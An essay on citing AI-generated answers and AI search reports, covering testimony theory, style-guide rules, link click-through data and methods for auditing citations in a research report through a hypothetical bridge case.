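An unsigned encyclopedia entry still passes this test because the publisher chose the contributor, an editor checked the text, and a reader who finds a mistake can have it corrected. Wikipedia is a harder case because no editor has to approve an entry before it appears, but people can see who changed what, argue about it and fix it. Even so, many teachers tell students not to cite Wikipedia for facts, which suggests they would want more accountability than this from an AI answer too.

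Instrument readings are the best counterexample. A thermometer can't be held accountable for its readings, and the person who reads it may know nothing about how it works. Scientists rely on it because someone has compared it with a standard and knows roughly how far off it tends to be. So the condition should probably be loosened to require either that someone is accountable for the claim or that people know how often this kind of source gets this kind of claim wrong.

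AI answers don't yet meet the looser condition either. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus explains that an error rate for ChatGPT wouldn't apply to Gemini, and it might not apply to ChatGPT a month later, because companies keep adjusting their products. The rate also depends on the topic and on how the user phrases the question. Even for AI Overviews alone, the two studies of support got such different results that a writer couldn't use either as a margin of error for a sentence about a bridge.

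This could change for narrow uses. If a company tested its product on the opening dates of roads and bridges, published the error rate and corrected mistakes when people reported them, citing the product for such a date would be fairly similar to citing a database. Accountability can also come from someone other than the company. If the council has an AI system write a history of the bridge, has an officer check it, and publishes it under its own name, the student can cite the council.

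Nogueira and Rein's other arguments are weaker. They worry that citing chatbots makes a model's prediction look like established fact, and that AI text then ends up in the training data of later models. This is a reasonable concern, but uncited AI text ends up in training data too. They also object that nobody could enforce a rule requiring people to cite chatbots, but nobody could enforce the disclosure they recommend either. They accept that scholars mostly read what they cite because of social pressure, without any enforcement, and the same pressure could work for citing chatbots as well as for disclosing their use.

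### When there is no single page to cite

The advice to cite the underlying page is easy to follow for the closure date. The student opens the council's notice, finds March 2019 and cites the notice. If the link instead leads to the page about repainting the bridge, the student knows the answer isn't safe to use and has to look elsewhere.

This advice is harder to follow when a claim combines several sources, such as the claim that closing the bridge tripled lorry traffic on Station Road. The student can cite pages for the closure and for the increase in traffic. To claim that one caused the other, they must either find someone who has studied it or make the inference themselves and defend it.

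If the student adopts the inference, an honest essay would give the evidence for it, present the conclusion as the student's own judgement, and disclose that an AI product suggested it. The student would then be responsible for defending the claim, whereas nobody would be if the essay cited the AI answer instead.

### Can a chatbot give testimony?

Philosophers have a related debate about testimony, which means learning something because somebody tells you. In Magnus's example, a student says they are from Vermont, and the teacher believes it, assuming that the student knows where they are from and is being sincere. On a standard view, a speaker must be both competent and sincere to be trustworthy.

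Magnus argues that chatbots can't meet these conditions. They can't be sincere, because sincerity means saying what you believe, and chatbots don't have beliefs in the usual sense. They also can't be authorities, because on Magnus's account a chatbot has a model of how people talk but no independent connection to the world they talk about. Magnus compares asking a chatbot for references to asking it to play chess. A system trained on everything people have written about chess may play decently and then make an illegal move. Getting genuine references requires a system that looks them up in library records.

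AI search now does something like that. One of Magnus's examples is the lawyers who in 2023 submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had told one of them that the cases were in legal databases, although it had no way to verify this. AI search can check such a claim, so the argument about authority is weaker for it than for the chatbots Magnus mostly discusses. Searching doesn't affect the argument about sincerity, because it wouldn't give beliefs to a model that had none.

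Other philosophers exclude machines for different reasons. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, sorts these reasons into three assumptions: that a testifier must intend to tell people something, must be open to blame for errors, and must be someone people can trust rather than merely rely on. Jennifer Lackey, for instance, holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons. Sanford Goldberg argues that if a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer.

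Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements, but no person is making them. She accepts that a passenger who finds out the voice is automated still has good reason to believe the train times. This seems right, and it means people can learn from an AI answer even if it isn't testimony. The passenger's confidence is reasonable partly because a railway company runs the announcements and has to deal with people who miss their trains because of a wrong announcement.

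Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output has to state something that can be true or false, no person can be directly involved in generating and delivering it, and it has to seem to the listener like something a person would say. The answer about Oxley Mill meets all three, and it would still meet them if it gave the wrong year. The category lets philosophers discuss what people learn from machines without treating the machines as people, but it doesn't settle whether the student should cite the answer, because the conditions don't include accuracy or accountability.

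In a master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) reaches a more divided conclusion, arguing that a language model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances but not as a credible ordinary testifier. Reductionism, one of the theories behind this argument, requires a hearer to have positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. You have such reasons when a friend who is usually right tells you that the main road is closed, but not when a new neighbour does, even if you have no reason for suspicion. DuVall finds that language models fail as ordinary testifiers under reductionism and under both of the main alternatives. The thesis's introduction is milder, and DuVall says there that people can trust a model in this role if they do a lot of work first.

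The student would do much of that work by opening the linked pages. But after reading the council's notice, the student doesn't need to rely on the model's answer.

Most of this debate is about whether to believe an AI answer, but citing one requires more than believing it. If a friend tells you a road is closed, you can reasonably believe them and drive another way. In an article about road closures, you would still look for the official notice, because your readers don't know your friend. Similarly, you can reasonably believe a chatbot that has served you well for a year, but your readers don't share that experience, so you would still look for another source to cite.

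### What APA, MLA and Chicago require

The three big American referencing styles are those of the American Psychological Association (APA), the Modern Language Association (MLA) and *The Chicago Manual of Style*. All three allow writers to cite AI text, but they differ on whose name goes first and whether the text belongs in the reference list.

| Style | Current rules | Author position | In the reference list? | Link |
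|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA | Revised September 2025 | The company | Yes | The chat's own address |
| MLA | Revised August 2025 | Left out; the entry starts with the prompt or a description | Yes | Share link preferred, otherwise the tool's address |
| Chicago | 18th edition, 2024 | The company, if the writer lists the chat | Not normally | Public link needed if listed |

In 2023, APA considered treating a chat as a personal communication but rejected this because "there is no person communicating". It instead treated the text as the output of an algorithm and credited the algorithm's author, which for ChatGPT meant OpenAI. The company is still credited as the author, but since 9 September 2025 writers have been able to cite a particular chat as well as the tool in general, according to Prague University of Economics and Business' *Update to GenAI citation rules according to APA*.

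MLA doesn't recommend treating the tool as an author, in line with the policy of its journal, *PMLA*. St. Charles Community College's *Citation Guides* reproduces an example entry that begins with a prompt about nature in *Mansfield Park*, followed by ChatGPT, the model, OpenAI as publisher, the date and a share link. The August 2025 revision added the preference for share links and a request that writers name the model.

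Chicago's 2023 advice let ChatGPT stand in as the author, with OpenAI as publisher. OpenAI now comes first in the bibliography entry for a pizza dough recipe in TCU's *Generative AI References in Chicago Style 18th Edition* (2026). But Chicago style normally leaves AI chats out of the bibliography. As Okanagan College explains, it groups them with personal communications and social media posts, which writers usually cite in the text or a note. According to The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources*, most kinds of writing need only a phrase in the text such as "generated by ChatGPT".

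Chicago's default seems the most sensible of the three. Readers tend to assume that a reference list shows the works the author relied on. In APA style, a writer can add an entry for ChatGPT because it supplied a quotation, because it edited the prose, or, according to UPRM's *APA 7 Guide (Publication Manual of the American Psychological Association)*, just to point out that the tool exists. A reader who sees "OpenAI" in the list can't tell why it is there, but the writer can explain the reason with a phrase in the text.

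None of these formats settles whether the text is good enough to cite. *How do I cite generative AI in MLA style?*, on Jerz's Literacy Weblog, defends citing chatbots on the grounds that students already cite encyclopedias and conversations, and that MLA's formula suits a conversation with a bot. The formula does suit one, but it would also suit a shop receipt, because it requires only a description, a date and a place to find the item.

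The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and Elsevier are stricter, and tell authors not to cite AI as an author. Nogueira and Rein, who reviewed the policies of seventeen publishers and academic organizations in 2024, interpret this as ruling out chatbots as information sources. That doesn't quite follow, because MLA's entries cite a chatbot's text without listing an author. Most of the other policies in their review didn't clearly address whether chatbots can be sources.

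### Rules for answers with links

APA and MLA both have advice that fits AI search better than their templates do. According to Augusta University's *APA 7th Citation Guide*, APA's current guidance is that writers needn't cite an AI tool they used for searching. They cite what they found, as they would after using Google.

MLA goes further with Google's AI Overviews and classes them as search results, which "are not a work". The library page of AISL, a school, reproduces MLA's explanation, including an example in which someone searched for how to use scare quotes and the overview gave a sentence about someone who "liked" a post on Facebook. The linked page gives that sentence as an example of when *not* to use scare quotes, so a writer who cited the overview would have passed on the opposite of the page's advice.

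There seems to be little reason to limit this rule to AI Overviews. When ChatGPT searches the web, it also produces a few paragraphs of prose with links. MLA has a template for citing ChatGPT's answer but not Google's, although both summarize other people's pages. ChatGPT's answer has a share link, which helps readers see what it contained, but the link doesn't make the advice about scare quotes more accurate.

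In practice the difference is smaller than it looks, because MLA also tells people to click through to the sources a chatbot links to. Its 2023 guidance, reproduced in University of Valley Forge's *MLA Format Style Guide*, gives the example of someone who asks Microsoft's Bing AI about a term from literary theory and follows its link to Oxford Reference. That person can then cite Oxford Reference, because Bing was "merely a research conduit".

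The same guidance lets a writer who doesn't want to do this treat the linked page as an indirect source, the kind that MLA marks with "qtd. in". But the writer has to know that the information came from that page. The only practical way to find out is to open the page, and a writer who has done that can cite it directly. The exception might still help someone who read a page that has since disappeared.

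### The people behind the text

Blechinger, a librarian, objects to the templates for another reason. A model can write about the green light in *The Great Gatsby* because many critics wrote about it first, and their work went into its training. In Blechinger's view, an entry that names OpenAI as the author hides those critics and credits the company with their ideas. APA's template is the worst of the three in this respect because it lists the company as the author.

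Blechinger discusses an alternative from the writing instructor Anna Mills, whose entry begins "Unknown human authors statistically remixed by ChatGPT". This restores some recognition to the human authors but, as Blechinger admits, is useless for finding anything. It also can't credit any particular critic, since nobody knows which ones influenced the sentence. MLA leaves out the author, which avoids crediting the company but doesn't credit the critics either.

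This objection is about training data, and it applies only partly to an answer that links to retrieved pages. When an AI search product summarizes a critic's essay and links to it, a student can open the essay and name its author. Citing OpenAI instead is arguably a worse omission than the one Blechinger describes, because the student could easily have avoided it.

The objection still holds for claims the links don't cover, such as those supported only by uncited pages or drawn only from training. A post-rationalised link can also credit the wrong person.

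In all of these cases, citing the linked page is still better than naming the company, provided the student has read the page and found the point there. The student then has a source for the claim, even if the model got it elsewhere, and a named person gets the credit. That person may not have been the first to have the idea, and finding out who was still takes ordinary scholarly work.

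## What a reader should be able to check in a research report

A student who wants to cite the page behind an AI answer has to open that page. Most readers of AI answers won't cite anything, and few of them open the links.

### Trust without clicking

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, reports a March 2024 experiment on whether links make people trust a chatbot more. About 300 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Some saw answers without links, and others saw one or five numbered links after each answer. Some of the participants who saw links were shown ones taken from other people's questions, which had nothing to do with the answer.

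People trusted answers with links more than answers without them, even when the links were random. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones, and five links raised it no more than one. The relevant links were the top results from a Google search that the website ran for each answer after ChatGPT had written it, so even those links weren't the source of the answer.

Participants checked the links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links, about 10%. Even that overstates how much they checked, because moving the mouse over a numbered link to show its web address counted as a check. People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but this may be because they were more likely to check answers they already doubted.

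Browsing records suggest that people rarely click on the sources in Google's AI Overviews. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found a click rate of about 1% among 900 American adults in March 2025. Pew repeated their searches in April and compared the next page each person had visited with the first three sources in the overview. This method missed clicks on any further sources, which lowers the figure, but it also counted clicks on ordinary results when the same page appeared in the overview, which raises it. Even if the true rate were three times as high, about 97 visits in 100 would end without a click on a source.

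The same people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one. That comparison is less reliable because Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of question than for others. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with an experiment. About a thousand Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed every overview for a random group, and hardly anyone noticed.

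On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. That is 38% fewer, or 39.8% fewer in the updated figures Agarwal (2026) presented in July. Removing the overviews didn't make people less satisfied with their searches.

People report clicking much more often than this. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often click the links. For chatbots, two articles on the institute's 2026 survey give different shares who regularly click through to news sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives 4%, while GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives 42%. Both are probably right, because about 10% of people use chatbots for news each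 week, and 42% of them is about 4% of everyone.

In a British survey for a publishers' association, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) adds that about a third of people who completely trust a source feel no need to open it, because its name is enough. The only figure from ChatGPT itself is weak evidence and comes from a leaked OpenAI file, described in MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links*, in which one of the best-performing pages received 4,238 clicks from 610,775 appearances, or 0.69%.

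Not clicking is often sensible, for example when someone only wants to know when a shop closes. But 59% of American adults now say they see AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier (Eddy 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). If people open so few links, a report should show readers as much as possible without a click.

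### Eight checks

The table lists eight checks in roughly the order a reader would do them. The last column mostly describes information that companies' APIs supply to developers, which readers see only if a developer displays it.

| What to check | What the product has to show | What products supply now |
|---|---|---|
| The page opens, and the reader can tell who published it and when | Address, title, author, publisher, date | Usually the address and title |
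| The passage behind the sentence | The page's own words | Anthropic: a short extract |
| Whether the passage supports the sentence | Which words of the answer the marker covers | Google and OpenAI: start and end positions |
| Which sentences have no citation | A visible mark on those sentences | No mark |
| Which claims are the system's own synthesis | A label, and a link for each part | No label |
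| How the system searched | Queries, pages opened, pages rejected and why | OpenAI: queries and pages; xAI: pages; neither gives reasons |
| Whether several pages are really one source | The origin of each page | xAI: one number for a repeated page |
| What the page contained at the time | Date of reading and a stored copy | Anthropic: the short extract |

### The page and the passage

The date of a page can reveal an error that a reader would miss by checking only whether the page supports the claim. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the wrong chief executive, and the PayPal article it cited probably named him too, but a date beside the link would have given the reader a reason to doubt the answer.

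For the second check, Anthropic's extracts come closest to what a reader needs. When developers supply their own documents, Anthropic also returns each extract's position in the document, so software could open the document there. But citations are off by default for these documents, and developers have to turn them on for all or none.

The product's software should copy the extract from the page, because a model that writes a quotation from memory can invent it. Rao and colleagues list invented quotations as a separate kind of citation failure, which their study of web addresses didn't measure. A program can catch most invented quotations by searching the page for the quoted words.

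An accurate extract can still mislead if it is too short. In MLA's example about scare quotes, an extract of only the one sentence would have seemed to confirm Google's overview. A report could easily show the sentences before and after it as well.

The reader then has to know which part of the answer the extract is meant to support. Google gives character positions that make this clear, but xAI gives only the position of the marker, so the reader has to guess how far back it applies. Onweller and colleagues' software relied on the same kind of guess, so it may have marked some good citations as failures.

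### Sentences without a page

A reader can easily miss an uncited sentence, as an example answer in xAI's guide shows. Asked what xAI is, Grok lists facts about the company. The item on its ownership ends with a link to Wikipedia, but the next item, on its headquarters and founding team, has no link. The next link comes at the end of a paragraph about an unrelated gaming project with a similar name, and goes to that project's site. Someone reading quickly could assume that one of these links covers the headquarters.

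Some answers have no markers. Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can't Fact-Check AI* asked six chatbots how the Enlightenment changed views of authorship and creativity, and only Copilot and Perplexity gave links. ChatGPT's 500-word answer contained dozens of claims, some very vague, and a reader would have had to research each one from scratch to verify it.

A product could put a grey line under every sentence without a citation. The citation positions that Google and OpenAI provide already give a developer most of the information needed. The underlining would make reports look worse, which may be one reason companies don't do it.

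A claim inferred from several sources needs a different mark, such as the label "inference from 1, 2 and 3". Users can ask an agent to add such labels, but the same model that makes the inferences then has to label them, and it may miss some.

### The record of the search

Medical researchers have a reporting standard for systematic reviews called PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses). Reviewers who follow it publish their search terms, the date of each search, and a flow chart that counts the records they found, the duplicates, the rejections at each stage and the studies that remained. They also name any study they left out that might seem to belong in the review, and explain why.

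Most of this would be easy for a Deep Research agent to report, since it can count everything it retrieves. A hypothetical report on the Oxley Mill bridge might state that 46 queries returned 1,400 results, that 1,100 of these were different pages, and that the agent opened 90 and cited 57. A reader could judge the report's thoroughness better from these numbers than from the number of links.

OpenAI's API provides much of the raw data for checking a report. It lists the addresses consulted and records each page the model opened and each search, usually with the query. xAI's list of addresses doesn't separate the pages the agent rejected from the others.

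Few people would read a list of 1,100 addresses, but they can search it. A reader who knows of a county traffic survey that the report doesn't mention can look for it there. If the survey isn't listed, the agent never found it, and another run with a better query might help. If the agent opened the survey but left it out of the report, the reader has a good reason to distrust its conclusion.

The reasons for rejecting a page are harder to get. An agent could write a reason for each rejection, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything after the fact. The reasons would be more reliable if the agent listed its criteria in the research plan before seeing any results, as systematic reviewers do. Critics could then check each rejection against those criteria.

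The record should also include any restrictions on the search. OpenAI lets developers limit a search to as many as 100 websites, or block as many as 100. One of its examples limits the search for a question about a diabetes drug to five medical sites, including PubMed and the World Health Organization, which seems sensible. But if a company blocked every site that criticized its products, the citations would look just as normal.

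### Copies and versions

xAI gives a page the same number each time an answer cites it, so a reader can see that markers 3, 3 and 3 are one page. This doesn't help with the haulage firm's press release, because the five news sites that published it have five addresses and would get five numbers. The count of different numbers is therefore only an upper limit on how many independent sources a report has.

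Software could group the word-for-word copies but would miss many rewritten ones. For an important figure, the reader still has to check where each article says the number came from. If all five attribute the £2 million to the same firm, the reader can stop counting links and look for the firm's calculation.

Finally, a reader should be able to check fixity, which means that a reference still leads to the same content as when the author made it. Links lose fixity quickly. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which over 70% of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer worked, and a Pew study in which a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared.

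A page that changes is a bigger problem than one that disappears, because the reader gets no error message. If the council corrects its notice from March to April, a report that accurately quoted March will seem to have misquoted it. Researchers who checked AI Overviews had this problem with weather forecasts. The model may not have read the live page, since OpenAI's API has a setting that restricts the model to stored copies. The link opens the current page, and the documented citation fields don't include the date of the copy.

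Scholars and courts already have ways to preserve the web pages they cite. Anyone can save a dated copy of a page in the Wayback Machine. Perma.cc, a service from Harvard's law library, gives authors a permanent link to a saved copy. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article at its own address, so a citation for Claude Shannon's birthplace could link to the exact text the model was given.

A Deep Research agent could save each cited page as it reads it, but many publishers would object to companies handing out full copies, especially of paywalled articles. As a compromise, the agent could show the date it read the page and a longer extract, and store a digital fingerprint of the page, a short code that changes if the text does. Readers could then use the fingerprint to check whether the page has changed, and the extract would preserve the part that mattered. Until products do this, readers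 can save their own copies of the few pages they depend on.

### Auditing eighty citations

Suppose a Deep Research report with 80 citation markers advises a council to reopen the Oxley Mill bridge to lorries. A councillor who has to vote on it would need two hours and forty minutes to check every link, at about two minutes each. The councillor checks ten at random instead, and all ten pages support the sentences that cite them.

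How bad could the other links be? If a share p of all the links is bad, the chance that n random checks find no bad ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual approach is to find the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every link checked is good, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.741, or about 26%, for ten checks and 1 − 0.905, or about 10%, for thirty. For about thirty checks or more, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a good approximation. If the error rate were above 26%, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding ten good links in a row. This is different from a 95% chance that the error rate is below 26%.

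The formula assumes an endless supply of links. With exactly 80, each check also shrinks the number left, so the limits are slightly lower:

| Checks, all passed | Time | Limit from the formula | Most bad links possible among 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 26% | 19 (24%) |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 14% | 9 (11%) |
| 30 | 60 minutes | 10% | 6 (7.5%) |

"Possible" here means consistent with the 95% limit. Ten random checks are good for exposing a terrible report, but much worse for telling a good report from a mediocre one. If 43% of the links were bad, as one study found for AI Overviews on health, all ten checks would pass less than one time in 200. With a 17% error rate, about the rate for quotations in medical journals, all ten would pass about one time in six.

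The ten links have to be chosen at random. Checking only the first ten could miss errors that may cluster in a later chapter, where the agent had more notes to keep track of. If one of the ten links fails, the limit rises to about 39%. The sample doesn't cover sentences without a marker, so the councillor should also pick some of those at random and see whether they can be confirmed.

### The claims behind the decision

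The ten random checks still leave the councillor badly prepared for the vote. The recommendation depends on three claims: that an inspection found the bridge can carry lorries (one link), that the closure costs local businesses £2 million a year (five links), and that the closure tripled lorry traffic on Station Road (three links). Ten links picked at random from the 80 will miss all nine of these 28% of the time, and will very rarely include them all.

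The councillor spends another eighteen minutes on the nine links. The inspection report says the bridge can carry lorries once the council has strengthened one pier, a condition the AI report left out. The five pages about the £2 million all repeat the haulage firm's press release. The three pages about Station Road give the right dates and counts, but none says the closure caused the increase.

Only the claim with the inspection link clearly misstates the page it links to. The report could pass an ordinary support check on 79 of its 80 links and still give the council no sound reason to reopen the bridge. An average error rate helps a reader decide whether to trust the background sections, but a reader with time for only a few checks should check the claims that would change the decision if they were wrong.

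The councillor can find those claims by asking whether the recommendation would still hold without each one. The year the bridge was built probably doesn't matter, but the cost of strengthening the pier does, and the report leaves it out. The calculation above shouldn't include these checks, because the councillor didn't choose them at random.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Plagiarism Today argues that if an AI answer needs checking, the reader can't remove the risk of error "without spending more time and energy than AI would save", and so has to accept the risk or do without the tool.

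This argument is good for the 500-word answer without links but less convincing for a report with good links, because confirming that a page gives a certain date is usually much quicker than finding the page. The councillor's nineteen checks took 38 minutes. Researching the bridge from scratch would probably have taken at least a day, and the councillor would have needed to check that work as well.

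The objection is stronger for things a report leaves out. No link leads to the missing cost of the pier, and readers can discover that the report ignored a body of evidence only if they know the subject or search for it. For someone who needs a complete picture, checking can take nearly as long as doing the research. A lawyer filing a brief also has to check every case in it, so random checks won't save much time.

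Software can do some of this checking. The link checker that almost eliminated dead links in Rao and colleagues' test is only 83 lines long. But it couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or asked for payment. For the bridge report, that would leave 8 to 16 links for a person to open. In a sample of the study's unclassified links, 89% were working or merely blocked.

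Programs that check support are less reliable. Rao and colleagues mention one, SemanticCite, with an accuracy of 84%. Suppose a checker were right 84% of the time about good and bad links alike, and 13 of the report's 80 links were bad. It would flag about 11 of the bad links and about 11 of the 67 good ones. The councillor could then check the 22 flagged links in 44 minutes, instead of all 80 in 160 minutes, but would miss about two bad ones. This saves enough time to be worthwhile, as long as nobody treats the unflagged links as proven.

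The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's. If the same model writes the report and checks it, it may misread a difficult page the same way twice. A support checker also cannot detect post-rationalisation when the page agrees with the sentence, and it will pass all five copies of the press release. Rao and colleagues report that another checker, CiteGuard, fails without warning when a web address is invented, so it makes sense to run a link checker first.

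Google's Gemini has offered a "Double Check" button that searches for pages supporting or contradicting an answer. Plagiarism Today found that it covered only a fraction of the claims and that many of its sources weren't credible. The links it gives aren't evidence of where the answer came from either. But a search for contradicting pages can turn up evidence that checking the report's own links would miss. For the bridge report, a search for reasons to keep lorries off the bridge might have found the cost of the pier.
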